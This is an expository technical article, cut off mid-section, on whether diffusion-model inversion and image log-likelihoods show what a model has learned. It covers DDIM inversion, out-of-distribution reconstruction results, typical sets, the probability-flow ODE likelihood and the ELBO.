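# Likelihood as a check on diffusion inversion, and its failure on out-of-distribution images

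## What does it mean to invert an image, and why does a good reconstruction need a check?

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen all work this way. A diffusion model can often also run in reverse, turning a real photograph into a vector of noise from which the same model regenerates nearly the same photograph. Researchers call this inversion, and they call the resulting vector the recovered noise.

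Inversion is mainly used to edit pictures, but some researchers have also used it as evidence of what a model has learned. Their argument, the inversion claim, is that a model represents an image or concept if inversion can reconstruct it. For example, they would conclude that a model represents churches if it can regenerate a picture of a church from some noise vector. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) uses both text prompts and inverted images to test models from which developers have tried to remove a concept.

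But diffusion models also reconstruct images unlike anything in their training data. To address this, one proposal adds a second test that measures how likely the image, or the noise recovered from it, is under the model. Judging this proposal requires knowing how inversion works and what "likely" means for a vector with thousands of coordinates.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts with the destruction of images. Take an image $z_0$, written as a long list of numbers, and mix it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

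$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The index $t$ runs from 0 to a final step $T$. The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases, so $z_0$ is the clean image and $z_T$ is almost pure noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, called the denoising network, takes the noisy array and the step number and predicts the noise mixed into the array. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

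To generate a new image, a sampler draws $z_T$ from the noise prior, a standard Gaussian whose coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. It then uses the network's predictions to work back from $z_T$ to $z_0$.

Text-to-image models also take a prompt, which a text encoder converts into a condition $c$, so the network's prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$. Samplers commonly compute one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerate the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes inversion harder.

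Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it adds and removes noise in a compressed space, not on the pixels. A separate pair of networks, the autoencoder, handles the compression. The encoder turns an image into a smaller array, and the decoder turns such an array back into an image. *Training-Free Inpainting Across Domains with a Frozen Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2026), which fills in missing parts of pictures with an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, describes the model as a text-conditioned denoising network that operates inside the autoencoder's space. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 512 by 512 pixel colour image holds 786,432 numbers, and the compressed array holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384. The starting noise has the same 16,384 coordinates.

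### Inversion, step by step

The original sampling procedure for diffusion models adds a little fresh randomness at every step, so one starting vector can lead to many different images. Inversion needs a procedure without that randomness. The usual choice is DDIM, short for denoising diffusion implicit models. Write $a_t$ for $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, the weight of the image in the mixture at step $t$, and $b_t$ for $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, the weight of the noise. In the deterministic form of DDIM each step has two parts. The sampler first uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean image:

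$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{a_t}$$

It then mixes the same predicted noise back in, at the slightly lower level that belongs to step $t-1$:

$$z_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat z_0 + b_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

Going the other way means solving these two equations for $z_t$, given $z_{t-1}$:

$$z_t = \frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}\,z_{t-1} + \left(b_t - \frac{a_t\,b_{t-1}}{a_{t-1}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

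Because $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation, the software needs the predicted noise to find $z_t$, but the network needs $z_t$ to predict the noise. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) explains that standard DDIM inversion instead gives the network $z_{t-1}$, the array already available, on the assumption that neighbouring steps are nearly alike. The error grows with the distance between the two, so inversion works best with many small steps and less well when the sampler takes few steps or applies guidance. Later methods reduce the error by repeating the calculation until both sides of the equation agree, or by adding a correction at each step.

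To invert a photograph with Stable Diffusion, the software first uses the encoder to compress it to $z_0$. It then applies the approximate formula for each step, typically 50 or 100 of them, to recover the noise $z_T$. To test the result, it runs ordinary DDIM sampling from $z_T$, decodes the output and compares it with the original. The match is never perfect. *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) points out that the two directions, although deterministic, are not strictly reversible. *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction* (2026) attributes the loss on real photographs to a slight mismatch between the backward and forward paths and to detail lost by the autoencoder itself.

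### Why every image has a noise vector

As its steps shrink, the DDIM update approaches the probability-flow ODE, a deterministic differential equation that carries images to noise and back with the same distribution at each time as the random diffusion process. The equation assigns a velocity to every point of image space at every moment. If the velocity varies smoothly enough from point to point, a standard theorem guarantees that exactly one path runs through each point at a given moment, so two paths can never merge.

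An exact solver can therefore start at any image, follow its path to noise, and return to the same image. The theorem requires a well-behaved network, but the network need not have trained on similar images, or on anything at all. A portrait, a child's drawing and a square of television static all have noise vectors. Because an exactly invertible flow can reconstruct any image, successful reconstruction does not show whether the model has learned that image.

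Even a network that has learned nothing about images can reconstruct one perfectly. If the network always predicts zero noise, each inversion step only multiplies the array by $a_t/a_{t-1}$, and the "recovered noise" after the last step is $a_T\,z_0$, a very faint copy of the image. Sampling from that copy divides by the same factors and returns $z_0$ exactly.

Something close to this happens in practice. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DDIM inversion through a randomly initialised network as a negative control, a case where the claim is known to be false. A classifier still recognised the target in 86 per cent of the reconstructions for one subject and 48 per cent for another, with 50 images per subject.

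One could reasonably defend the inversion claim because real inversion is approximate, and a trained network might make larger errors on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. If so, the quality of the reconstruction would still carry some information, even though the existence of a noise vector carries none. Whether the errors differ has to be tested experimentally.

### Face models that reconstruct doodles

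The main evidence comes from *Understanding the Generalization of Pretrained Diffusion Models on Out-of-Distribution Data* (AAAI 2024), by Ramachandran, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. They used three diffusion models trained only on FFHQ, a collection of aligned portrait photographs, to invert and reconstruct images from four other collections: ImageNet (photographs of objects and animals), ImageNet Sketches, dSprites (simple geometric shapes) and QuickDraw (doodles).

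All four are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a face model, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data. To put a number on this, Ramachandran and colleagues used the Proxy A-Distance, which reflects how easily a classifier can tell two collections apart. They counted anything above 1.50 as OOD. CelebA, another set of faces, scored 1.39 against FFHQ, and the four test collections scored between 1.98 and 2.28. (Under the usual definition the measure cannot exceed 2, so the paper presumably scales it differently. The ordering is what one would expect.)

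For comparison, they inverted the same collections with generative adversarial networks (GANs), older generators that turn a noise vector into an image in a single pass. *Image Inversion* (2025), a survey, defines inverting a generator as finding the code whose output comes as close as possible to the given image. A GAN has no built-in reverse direction, so inverting one typically means searching for a code, with no assurance that a good one exists. One of the three baselines, SPHInX, is designed to invert OOD images with a GAN trained on FFHQ. The other two, StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN, were trained on ImageNet, and each got 2,000 rounds of optimisation.

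The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR), in decibels. A PSNR of 32 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 per cent of the full brightness range at each pixel, and 20 dB to an error of 10 per cent.

| Model (training data) | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketches | dSprites | QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder, DAE (FFHQ) | 32.14 | 31.77 | 32.09 | 32.04 |
| D2C (FFHQ) | 31.68 | 30.82 | 32.03 | 31.86 |
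| Latent diffusion model (FFHQ) | 31.84 | 30.96 | 31.67 | 32.01 |
| SPHInX, GAN (FFHQ) | 27.63 | 21.79 | 27.69 | 23.06 |
| StyleGAN-XL, GAN (ImageNet) | 26.83 | 20.85 | 24.87 | 22.68 |
| BigGAN, GAN (ImageNet) | 23.37 | 19.63 | 24.72 | 22.23 |

The diffusion models scored between 30.8 and 32.1 dB on every dataset. The ImageNet results are the hardest to reconcile with the inversion claim. Two of the GANs were trained on ImageNet and the diffusion models only on faces, yet the diffusion models reconstructed ImageNet photographs better by about 5 to 9 dB. If reconstruction quality measured how well a model had learned a kind of image, these results would mean that the face models had learned ImageNet better than two models trained to generate it.

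Ramachandran and colleagues treat the result as a strength of diffusion models, which can represent and edit images far from their training data. They explain this by saying that diffusion models lack "prior holes", regions that the noise prior covers but inverted images never reach, because the noising process ends in a standard Gaussian wherever it starts. That is true of the random noising process, which adds independent noise to any image until little else remains. But the single vector that deterministic inversion returns for a doodle need not resemble a draw from that Gaussian.

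Part of the performance comes from components outside the diffusion process. The DAE has a second network, a semantic encoder, that passes a summary of the input image to the denoiser. D2C and the latent diffusion model each compress the image with an autoencoder before diffusion and decode the result afterwards. An autoencoder trained on faces has to learn edges, gradients and patches of colour, which also occur in doodles. The published comparison has no row for the autoencoders alone, so we cannot tell how much of the 31 or 32 dB they account for. The figures may be so close together because the encoders and decoders limit how accurate the reconstructions can be.

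An experiment without any autoencoder answers most of this worry. In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a model that works directly on 256 by 256 pixels and was trained only on dog faces. They inverted and reconstructed 1,000 test images from outside that domain with deterministic DDIM. The mean absolute error was 0.073 for dogs, 0.073 for human faces, 0.074 for churches, 0.072 for bedrooms, 0.077 for simulated radiation fields from astrophysics, and 0.067 for galaxies. The model reconstructed galaxies slightly better than dogs. The defender's reply therefore fails in this case, because the errors, though real, do not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

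Yet a model trained on dogs does not generate churches in ordinary use. According to Zhu and colleagues, when the starting vector is drawn at random from the noise prior, the output always falls in the training domain. Noise vectors that lead to churches exist, but the sampler in effect never draws one. Reconstructing a church shows that such a vector exists but not how probable it is, so a useful check would measure that probability.

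The recovered noise may also carry a usable signal. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish noise recovered from dog images from noise recovered from each of the other domains, and it was right in 97 to 100 per cent of held-out cases. The classifier learned from examples of both domains, but a check on the inversion claim usually has to work without such examples. Researchers therefore turn to likelihood, which can be computed from the model and the image alone.

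### Density, nats and the typical set

For a continuous quantity, the probability of any exact value is zero, so statisticians work with probability density, the amount of probability per unit of volume around a point. A model's likelihood for an image is its density at that image. Because these densities are extremely large or small, people report their logarithm, often as the negative log-likelihood (NLL). A lower NLL means a higher density. Natural logarithms give the NLL in nats. Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts nats to bits, and dividing again by the number of coordinates gives bits per dimension, which allows comparison between images of different sizes.

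File compression shows why likelihood looks like the right supplement to inversion. A lossless compressor restores every file perfectly, including kinds of file its designers never considered, so perfect restoration doesn't show which files suit the compressor. Compressed size is a better guide, because a good compressor gives shorter codes to data that is more probable under its model. The ideal code length is the NLL, apart from a constant that depends on numerical precision.

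Unlike a probability, a probability density depends on the units of measurement. For the same image of 16,384 numbers, the NLL with brightness stored on a scale from 0 to 1 differs from the NLL on a scale from 0 to 255 by 16,384 × ln 255, or about 90,800 nats. The difference is the same for every image of this size, so NLLs computed on the same scale can still be compared, but a single NLL means little on its own.

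For the noise prior the formula is short. If $z$ has $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z) = \frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}$$

where $\lVert z\rVert$, the norm, is the length of the vector. The first term is a constant, so the prior density of a noise vector depends on its length and on nothing else. Rearranging the coordinates into stripes, or into the outline of a face, changes nothing as long as the length stays the same.

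Stable Diffusion 1.4's noise has $d = 16{,}384$ dimensions. The squared norm of a random draw has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, a standard result that Xiang and colleagues also use, so the typical norm is close to $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. The constant term is about 15,056 nats and the other term averages 8,192, which gives a mean NLL of about 23,248 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2} \approx 90.5$. The density is highest at the zero vector, where the NLL equals the constant term.

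| Vector with 16,384 coordinates | Norm | NLL in nats | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0 | 15,056 | 1.33 |
| Typical draw, shortened by 10 per cent | 115.2 | 21,691 | 1.91 |
| Typical draw | 128 | 23,248 | 2.05 |
| Every coordinate equal to 1 | 128 | 23,248 | 2.05 |

The zero vector has the highest density of any point in the space, more than 8,000 nats above a typical draw, but no sampler will ever draw it or anything near it because there is so little volume near the centre. Halving the distance from the centre, from 128 to 64, multiplies the density by about $e^{6144}$ but divides the surface area at that distance by $2^{16383}$, or about $e^{11356}$. The balance between density and surface area puts almost all draws in a thin shell. With these figures, a textbook bound quoted by Zhu and colleagues puts all but about 0.03 per cent of draws at a norm between 123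 and 133.

This shell is the typical set, the region where nearly all samples of a distribution fall. In high dimensions it need not contain the densest point. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will never occur in practice.

A vector can therefore be "likely" in two senses. It can have a high density, or it can resemble the draws that the distribution actually produces. The zero vector is likely only in the first sense. The useless network from the earlier example recovers noise that is a faint copy of the image. This noise vector is very short, so its NLL is close to the minimum, and a check that rewarded high density under the noise prior would give nearly the best possible score to a network that had learned nothing. The image log-likelihood, which is the log of the model's density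 at the image itself, also includes a correction for how much the flow stretches or shrinks space. This correction heavily penalizes a flow that squeezes every image towards zero.

The vector of ones in the last row of the table shows a different weakness. It is flat, yet it has exactly the norm and density of a typical draw, so a check for a typical NLL would catch the zero vector but miss this one.

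In practice, recovered noise does not lie neatly in the shell either. In the pixel-space dog model, the noise has 196,608 coordinates, and two independent draws from the prior should be about 627 apart, with a variation of only about 1. Zhu and colleagues measured average distances of 607 between noise vectors recovered from dogs and 609 to 612 for the other domains. All of these distances are far too short, and those for dogs, the familiar images, deviate the most.

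### What a useful check must do

A useful check must give a different result for content the model never learned. Reconstruction fails this requirement, and the only way to find out whether a replacement meets it is to run the replacement on negative controls. One such control is to put doodles through a face model, and a harsher one is to put photographs through a randomly initialised network. High scores on images the model did learn are not enough, because a check that passes every image would also produce them.

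The check also has to ignore an image's smoothness and texture, which both affect the recovered noise. Staniszewski and colleagues generated images from known noise, inverted them, and compared the recovered noise with the original. Neighbouring values in true noise are almost unrelated, and the strongest correlations within small patches averaged about 0.04. In recovered noise, that average ranged from 0.045 to 0.50 depending on the model. The recovered noise also varied less where the image was plain, such as in sky, sea or an empty background. For SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, its standard deviation was 0.87 in plain areas and 0.96 elsewhere, compared with 1.0 for true noise.

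These small differences add up because the NLL sums over every coordinate. If the two SDXL values held throughout a vector of 16,384 numbers with mean zero, the log-density of the recovered noise would be about 1,350 nats higher for the plain image than for the textured one. That gap is about 15 standard deviations of the NLL under the noise prior. A check based on this density could therefore score a blank wall higher than a crowded street, regardless of what the model had learned about either.

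Finally, the result should not depend on the inversion method. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) compared several methods on the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they failed in different ways. In one example, DDIM inversion and AIDI lost important features of a face, ReNoise returned an entirely black image because its optimisation became unstable, and EasyInv over-saturated the picture.

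The recovered noise can change without making the reconstruction worse. Staniszewski and colleagues found that much of the error in plain areas arises in the first tenth of the inversion steps, and that replacing the earliest steps with ordinary random noising removes most of the unwanted correlation without harming the reconstruction. Two laboratories could therefore invert the same photograph with the same model, get equally good reconstructions, and report different densities for the recovered noise. A likelihood used to support an inversion claim needs to be reported with the solver, the number of steps, the prompt and the guidance setting, along with evidence that the conclusion holds when these change.

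## How is the log-likelihood of an image computed with the probability-flow ODE?

Computing an image's log-likelihood requires both the density of the recovered noise and a running total of how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the path from image to noise. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) showed how to do this for diffusion models, and later papers build on its procedure.

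### From random noising to a deterministic flow

Training adds noise to an image in one jump, from $z_0$ to $z_t$. One can also describe the process as a continuous series of tiny changes, using a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

$$dz = f(z,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$$

Here $f$ is the drift, which changes the image deterministically, and $dw$ is a tiny Gaussian noise increment, scaled by $g(t)$. Stable Diffusion and similar models use a "variance-preserving" process, in which the drift $-\tfrac12\beta(t)z$ slowly shrinks the image while the random term, scaled by $\sqrt{\beta(t)}$, adds noise at a matching rate. A "variance-exploding" process has no drift, so noise accumulates without the image shrinking.

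As the noise spreads, the density $p_t(z)$ of the noisy images changes. Song and colleagues rewrote the equation that governs this change and found a deterministic velocity that produces exactly the same densities at every time:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z,t) - \tfrac12\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_z \log p_t(z)$$

This is the probability-flow ODE. The gradient $\nabla_z \log p_t(z)$, called the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Random noise spreads probability from dense regions to sparse ones, and the second term of the ODE has the same effect because it moves every point toward lower density.

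The true score of natural images is unknown, but the denoising network estimates it. In the notation used for DDIM, the estimated score is $s_\theta(z,t) = -\epsilon_\theta(z,t)/b_t$, the negated predicted noise divided by the noise level. Replacing the true score with this estimate gives the learned ODE, whose velocity we write as $h_\theta(z,t)$.

### The prior term and the volume term

Imagine a small cloud of images around the one of interest. If the flow spreads the cloud over ten times its original volume, the probability inside becomes ten times thinner. The density at the image is therefore the density at the recovered noise multiplied by the growth in volume. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

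$$\log p_0(z_0) = \underbrace{\log p_T(z_T)}_{\text{prior term}} + \underbrace{\int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot h_\theta(z_t,t)\,dt}_{\text{volume term}}$$

The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot h_\theta$ is the rate at which the flow expands space around a point. It equals the sum of the derivatives of each coordinate's velocity with respect to that coordinate. The instantaneous change-of-variables formula states that the log-density along a trajectory changes at the rate $-\nabla\!\cdot h_\theta$.

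A one-dimensional case can be solved by hand. Suppose an "image" is a single number $x$, the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the process adds noise of variance 99 without shrinking anything. The noisy data end up with variance 100, so the noise prior in this example has a standard deviation of 10. If $t$ stands for the variance added so far, the score is $-x/(1+t)$ and the ODE is

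$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x}{2(1+t)}, \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad x_t = x_0\sqrt{1+t}$$

By $t = 99$ the flow has multiplied every number by 10. For $x = 2$ the recovered noise is 20, and the prior term is $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\cdot 100) - 20^2/200 = -5.222$. The divergence is $1/(2(1+t))$, and its integral from $t = 0$ to $t = 99$ is $\tfrac12\ln 100 = 2.303$. The prior term and the integral add up to $-2.919$, which is the true log-density of the data at $x = 2$.

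The volume term in this example is 2.303 for every $x$, because the derivative of the velocity does not depend on $x$. For Gaussian data in any number of dimensions, the volume term is likewise the same for every $x$, because the score of a Gaussian is linear. The prior term alone would therefore rank images correctly if the data were Gaussian.

Photographs are far from Gaussian, and for non-Gaussian data the volume term differs from point to point. Suppose, for example, that the data are split equally between two narrow peaks centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Paths on a line cannot cross, so the flow sends each percentile of the data to the same percentile of the noise, which is enough to compute both terms.

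| Data | $x$ | Recovered noise | Prior term | Volume term | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 0 | 0 | −3.22 | +2.30 | −0.92 |
| One Gaussian | 2 | 20 | −5.22 | +2.30 | −2.92 |
| Two peaks | 0 | 0 | −3.22 | −4.31 | −7.53 |
| Two peaks | 1 | 6.7 | −3.45 | +3.22 | −0.23 |

In the two-peak case, 0 lies in the gap between the peaks, where almost no data fall, and 1 lies at a peak. By symmetry, the recovered noise for 0 is also 0, the densest point of the noise prior, so 0 has a better prior term than 1. A check that scored only the recovered noise would therefore rank 0 above 1. The volume term reverses this order, because the flow squeezes the region around 0 about 75-fold and stretches the region around 1 about 25-fold.

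The split between the prior term and the volume term depends on which noising process is chosen. If the process in the Gaussian example were variance-preserving, the flow would leave every number unchanged, so the prior term at 2 would be −2.919 and the volume term would be zero. Only the sum of the two terms describes the image, because it is the same under either process.

The volume term can be very large. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the final image weight $a_T$ is about 0.068, so the network that always predicts zero noise multiplies each of the 16,384 coordinates by that factor. Its volume term is $16{,}384 \times \ln 0.068$, or about −44,000 nats. For a compressed image whose values have a variance near 1, the prior term is about −15,100 nats, which brings the total to about −59,100. Treating the compressed image itself as a draw from a standard Gaussian gives a much higher value, about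 −23,200.

### The computation, step by step

1. **Dequantise the image.** Digital brightness values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a continuous density could grow without limit by placing narrow spikes on them. The software therefore adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each value.
2. **Integrate to noise.** An ODE solver follows the path from the image to $z_T$. Song and colleagues used a standard adaptive method, RK45, with error tolerances of $10^{-5}$. They started at $t = 10^{-5}$ because the calculation becomes unstable at exactly zero.
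3. **Accumulate the volume term.** At each point along the path, the software estimates the divergence and the solver integrates it together with the image.
4. **Add the prior term**, which depends only on the recovered noise.
5. **Convert to bits per dimension.** If the model works with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the software also adds 8 bits to the result, since $\log_2 256 = 8$.

The third step is the expensive one. An exact divergence requires a separate derivative calculation for each coordinate. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each evaluation would need 3,072 of these calculations. The Skilling-Hutchinson estimator replaces them with one. It draws a random vector $v$, called a probe, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

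$$v^{\mathsf T} J\, v$$

where $J$ is the matrix of all the derivatives of the velocity. The average of this quantity over many probes equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $J$, which is the divergence.

For example, suppose the matrix has diagonal entries 3 and 2, and both off-diagonal entries are 1. The divergence is 5. The probe (1, 1) gives 7 and the probe (1, −1) gives 3, which average to 5. The off-diagonal entries shift each estimate, but their contributions cancel on average. Automatic differentiation computes $v^{\mathsf T}J$ with about as much computation as evaluating the velocity once, without storing the whole matrix.

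The estimator is unbiased, so averaging enough runs makes its error as small as needed. Song and colleagues averaged five runs over the test set for their published figures. Checking an individual image is harder because the errors cannot average out over thousands of images. If two images differ by 50 nats and repeated runs on one image scatter by 100, a single run on each cannot reliably rank them.

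Bits per dimension can make such differences look small. A CIFAR-10 model with an NLL of 3.16 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for raw storage, has an average NLL of about 6,700 nats per image. A change of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 21 nats per image.

The procedure also takes far longer than ordinary inversion. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) reported in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* that their solver typically evaluated the network around 450 to 550 times, compared with the 50 or 100 steps that DDIM inversion usually takes. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* that the procedure takes two to three minutes for a single batch of images with the models of the 2020 paper.

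Some settings change the computed likelihood as well as the amount of computation. The 2020 paper found that starting closer to $t = 0$ generally gave better likelihoods, although images generated with different starting times looked the same. The dequantisation method also affects the likelihood. Adding uniform noise gives, on average, a lower bound on the log-probability of the original whole-number image. Song, Murray and colleagues also tried variational dequantisation, in which a second network learns what noise to add. This tightened the bound and improved one model's NLL from 3.16 to 3.04 bits per dimension without changing the diffusion model's training. Likelihoods are therefore comparable only when the dequantisation is the same.

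### What "exact" covers

Papers often call the result an exact likelihood, meaning that the only errors in computing the learned ODE's density come from the solver and the probes. More computation reduces both errors. The learned density can still be a poor match for the distribution of the training data.

Testing that match requires data whose true density is known. In *Score-Based Diffusion Models as Principled Priors for Inverse Imaging*, Feng, Smith and colleagues (2023) fitted a Gaussian to face photographs reduced to 16 by 16 grey pixels. They trained a diffusion model on samples from it and compared the model's log-likelihoods with the true ones. The two agreed closely on 128 new samples, with an $R^2$ of about 0.98. They also agreed well on reduced CIFAR-10 photographs, which are OOD for this model.

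The test uses Gaussian data, for which the correct volume term is the same for every image, and the network kept it roughly constant. This is encouraging, particularly for OOD images, where one might expect the network's output to be meaningless. But the test does not show whether a network can follow the large variations in this term that real photographs produce.

Lu and colleagues found a failure in a case that looks even easier, a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. They trained a variance-exploding model in the usual way and computed its ODE density, which was badly wrong around $x = -0.25$.

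The cause lies in what training controls. The usual loss rewards the network for accurate values of the score, but the volume term depends on the score's derivatives, and a curve can run very close to another while having quite different slopes. Lu and colleagues made this precise by splitting the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the true density to the model's density over the data, into three parts:

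$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{ODE}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_T\,\|\,p_T) + \mathcal J_{\mathrm{SM}} + \mathcal J_{\mathrm{Diff}}$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_T\,\|\,p_T)$ measures how far the fully noised data is from the noise prior and is usually very small. $\mathcal J_{\mathrm{SM}}$ is the weighted squared error of the score, which training reduces. $\mathcal J_{\mathrm{Diff}}$ involves the mismatch between the network's output and the true score of the density that the ODE generates, and ordinary training does not control it. When Lu and colleagues also trained the network to match second- and third-order derivatives, the density in the one-dimensional example was accurate.

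The problem affects image models too. Lu and colleagues cite about 3.45 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for variance-exploding models and about 3.13 for variance-preserving ones, a gap of roughly 680 nats per image. Yet in the 2020 paper by Song and colleagues, the best variance-exploding model produced better pictures, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.20 against 2.41 for the best variance-preserving models. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

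The training loss has a similar effect. Song, Murray and colleagues changed how strongly the loss weighted each noise level, and adjusted the sampling of noise levels to match, but kept the architecture and data the same. The NLL on CIFAR-10 improved from 3.16 to 2.95 bits per dimension, or about 450 nats per image, while the FID worsened from 3.98 to 6.03. A difference in likelihood between two models can therefore come mostly from the noising process or the loss, rather than from which images each model has learned. Comparing two images under one model avoids this particular problem.

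The recovered noise seems to be more stable than the density. In the 2020 paper, Song and colleagues trained two networks of different depth on CIFAR-10 and encoded the same 16 images with both. The noise vectors nearly matched in every coordinate. In theory, this should happen with well-trained networks, because the noising process has no trainable parts, so the data distribution determines the whole path. But the images came from the networks' training domain, so the result is weak evidence about images for which neither network estimates the score well.

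### The random sampler and the ELBO

Many diffusion models generate images with a random sampler, which follows an SDE back from noise and adds randomness along the way. This sampler uses the same network as the ODE, but the two can have different densities. Song, Murray and colleagues proved that the densities are equal if the network's output is the exact score of some noising process that ends in the noise prior. Trained networks only approximate this condition, so a likelihood computed with the ODE is the likelihood under the deterministic sampler, even if the model's images are generated with the random one.

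No standard method computes the random sampler's density exactly, because countless random paths can lead to the same image and the density is an integral over all of them. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (Pauline, Höppe et al., 2025) explains that estimating this integral by averaging over randomly drawn paths fails in high dimensions, because almost every path contributes practically nothing to the estimate for a particular image.

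The usual solution is to start from the image and consider only the noisy versions that the forward process produces from it. This yields the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a number that never exceeds the SDE log-likelihood. In the form given by Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, and rewritten in the notation used here, it is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(z_0) = C - \tfrac12 e^{\lambda_T}\lVert z_0\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\int_0^T \left|\frac{d\lambda_t}{dt}\right|\,\mathbb E_\epsilon\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(a_t z_0 + b_t\epsilon,\,t) - \epsilon\rVert^2\,dt$$

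where $\lambda_t = \ln(a_t^2/b_t^2)$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio and $C$ is a constant. The second term is small because little of the image remains at the end. The integral adds up the network's denoising errors on noisy copies of the image, with a weight for each noise level. An image gets a high ELBO if the network can accurately predict the noise that someone has mixed into it.

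Computing the ELBO doesn't require inversion, so it avoids the errors of DDIM inversion. But it requires many random noise draws, and the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is unknown for any given image.

| Quantity | Density it describes | Available for a given photograph? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODE log-likelihood | Deterministic sampler | Yes | Solver and random probes |
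| SDE log-likelihood | Random sampler | No exact method | |
| ELBO | Lower bound for the random sampler | Yes | Unknown gap, random noise draws |
| Running SDE estimate | Random sampler, too high on average | No, only for images during generation | Error in the learned score |

In practice, the ODE values and the bound rise and fall together. For a variance-preserving model on CIFAR-10, Song, Murray and colleagues measured an average ODE NLL of 3.16 bits per dimension and a bound of 3.28. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the same type of model gave 3.90 and 3.96. The bound is proven only for the random sampler, but it also lay above the ODE's NLL in all their settings. The CIFAR-10 gap of 0.12 bits per dimension is about 256 nats per image, so using ODE values for some images and ELBO values for others would create false differences.

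Karczewski and colleagues introduced the running estimate in the last row of the table. Their method updates a log-density at every step of the random sampler, using only the network's output and the random noise, both of which the sampler already has. It therefore needs no extra network evaluations and works with any trained model, whereas the divergence in the ODE formula takes roughly twice as much computation as the score. Karczewski and colleagues report that Skreta and colleagues independently discovered the underlying equation in 2025.

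Karczewski and colleagues compared the running estimate with the ODE density using two models they trained on CIFAR-10, one for likelihood and one for image quality. They generated 512 images from each model and computed both values for every image. The correlation was 0.996 for the model trained for likelihood and 0.999 for the one trained for image quality. The running estimate was larger than the ODE value for every image, and the ELBO was lower. They also showed that the average difference between the running estimate and the ELBO is an upper bound on the average error of each.

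These correlations suggest that the choice between ODE and SDE densities hardly changes the ranking of a model's own samples. They are weaker evidence about the images that matter for an inversion claim, because all 512 images came from the model being tested, and the learned score should be most accurate on such images. The experiment did not include OOD images, such as doodles scored by a face model, and the two densities could differ more on those.

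The saving in time does not carry over to the check either, because an inversion claim concerns an image that someone supplies, and the estimate that needs no extra computation exists only for images that the sampler has just generated. For supplied images, Karczewski and colleagues derived a version that runs from image to noise, but it requires the divergence again. Its average over random paths gives the ELBO. The method is useful for studying what a model generates, but scoring a real photograph still takes about as much computation as before.

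Better training cannot entirely close the gap between the ELBO and the SDE likelihood in standard models, because an SDE with linear drift cannot turn non-Gaussian data into an exact Gaussian in finite time. All the processes described above have linear drift. Karczewski and colleagues point to newer models with a nonlinear noising process, in which both the ELBO and the running estimate could in principle become exact. Stable Diffusion is not one of these models, so this does not help in judging it.

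### What changes for text-to-image models

The methods above apply most directly to models that work on pixels and take no prompt. In Stable Diffusion, the ODE runs in the autoencoder's compressed space, so the formula gives a density for the compressed array, not the original pixels. The decoder's outputs form a surface with zero volume in pixel space, and a real photograph almost never lies exactly on it.

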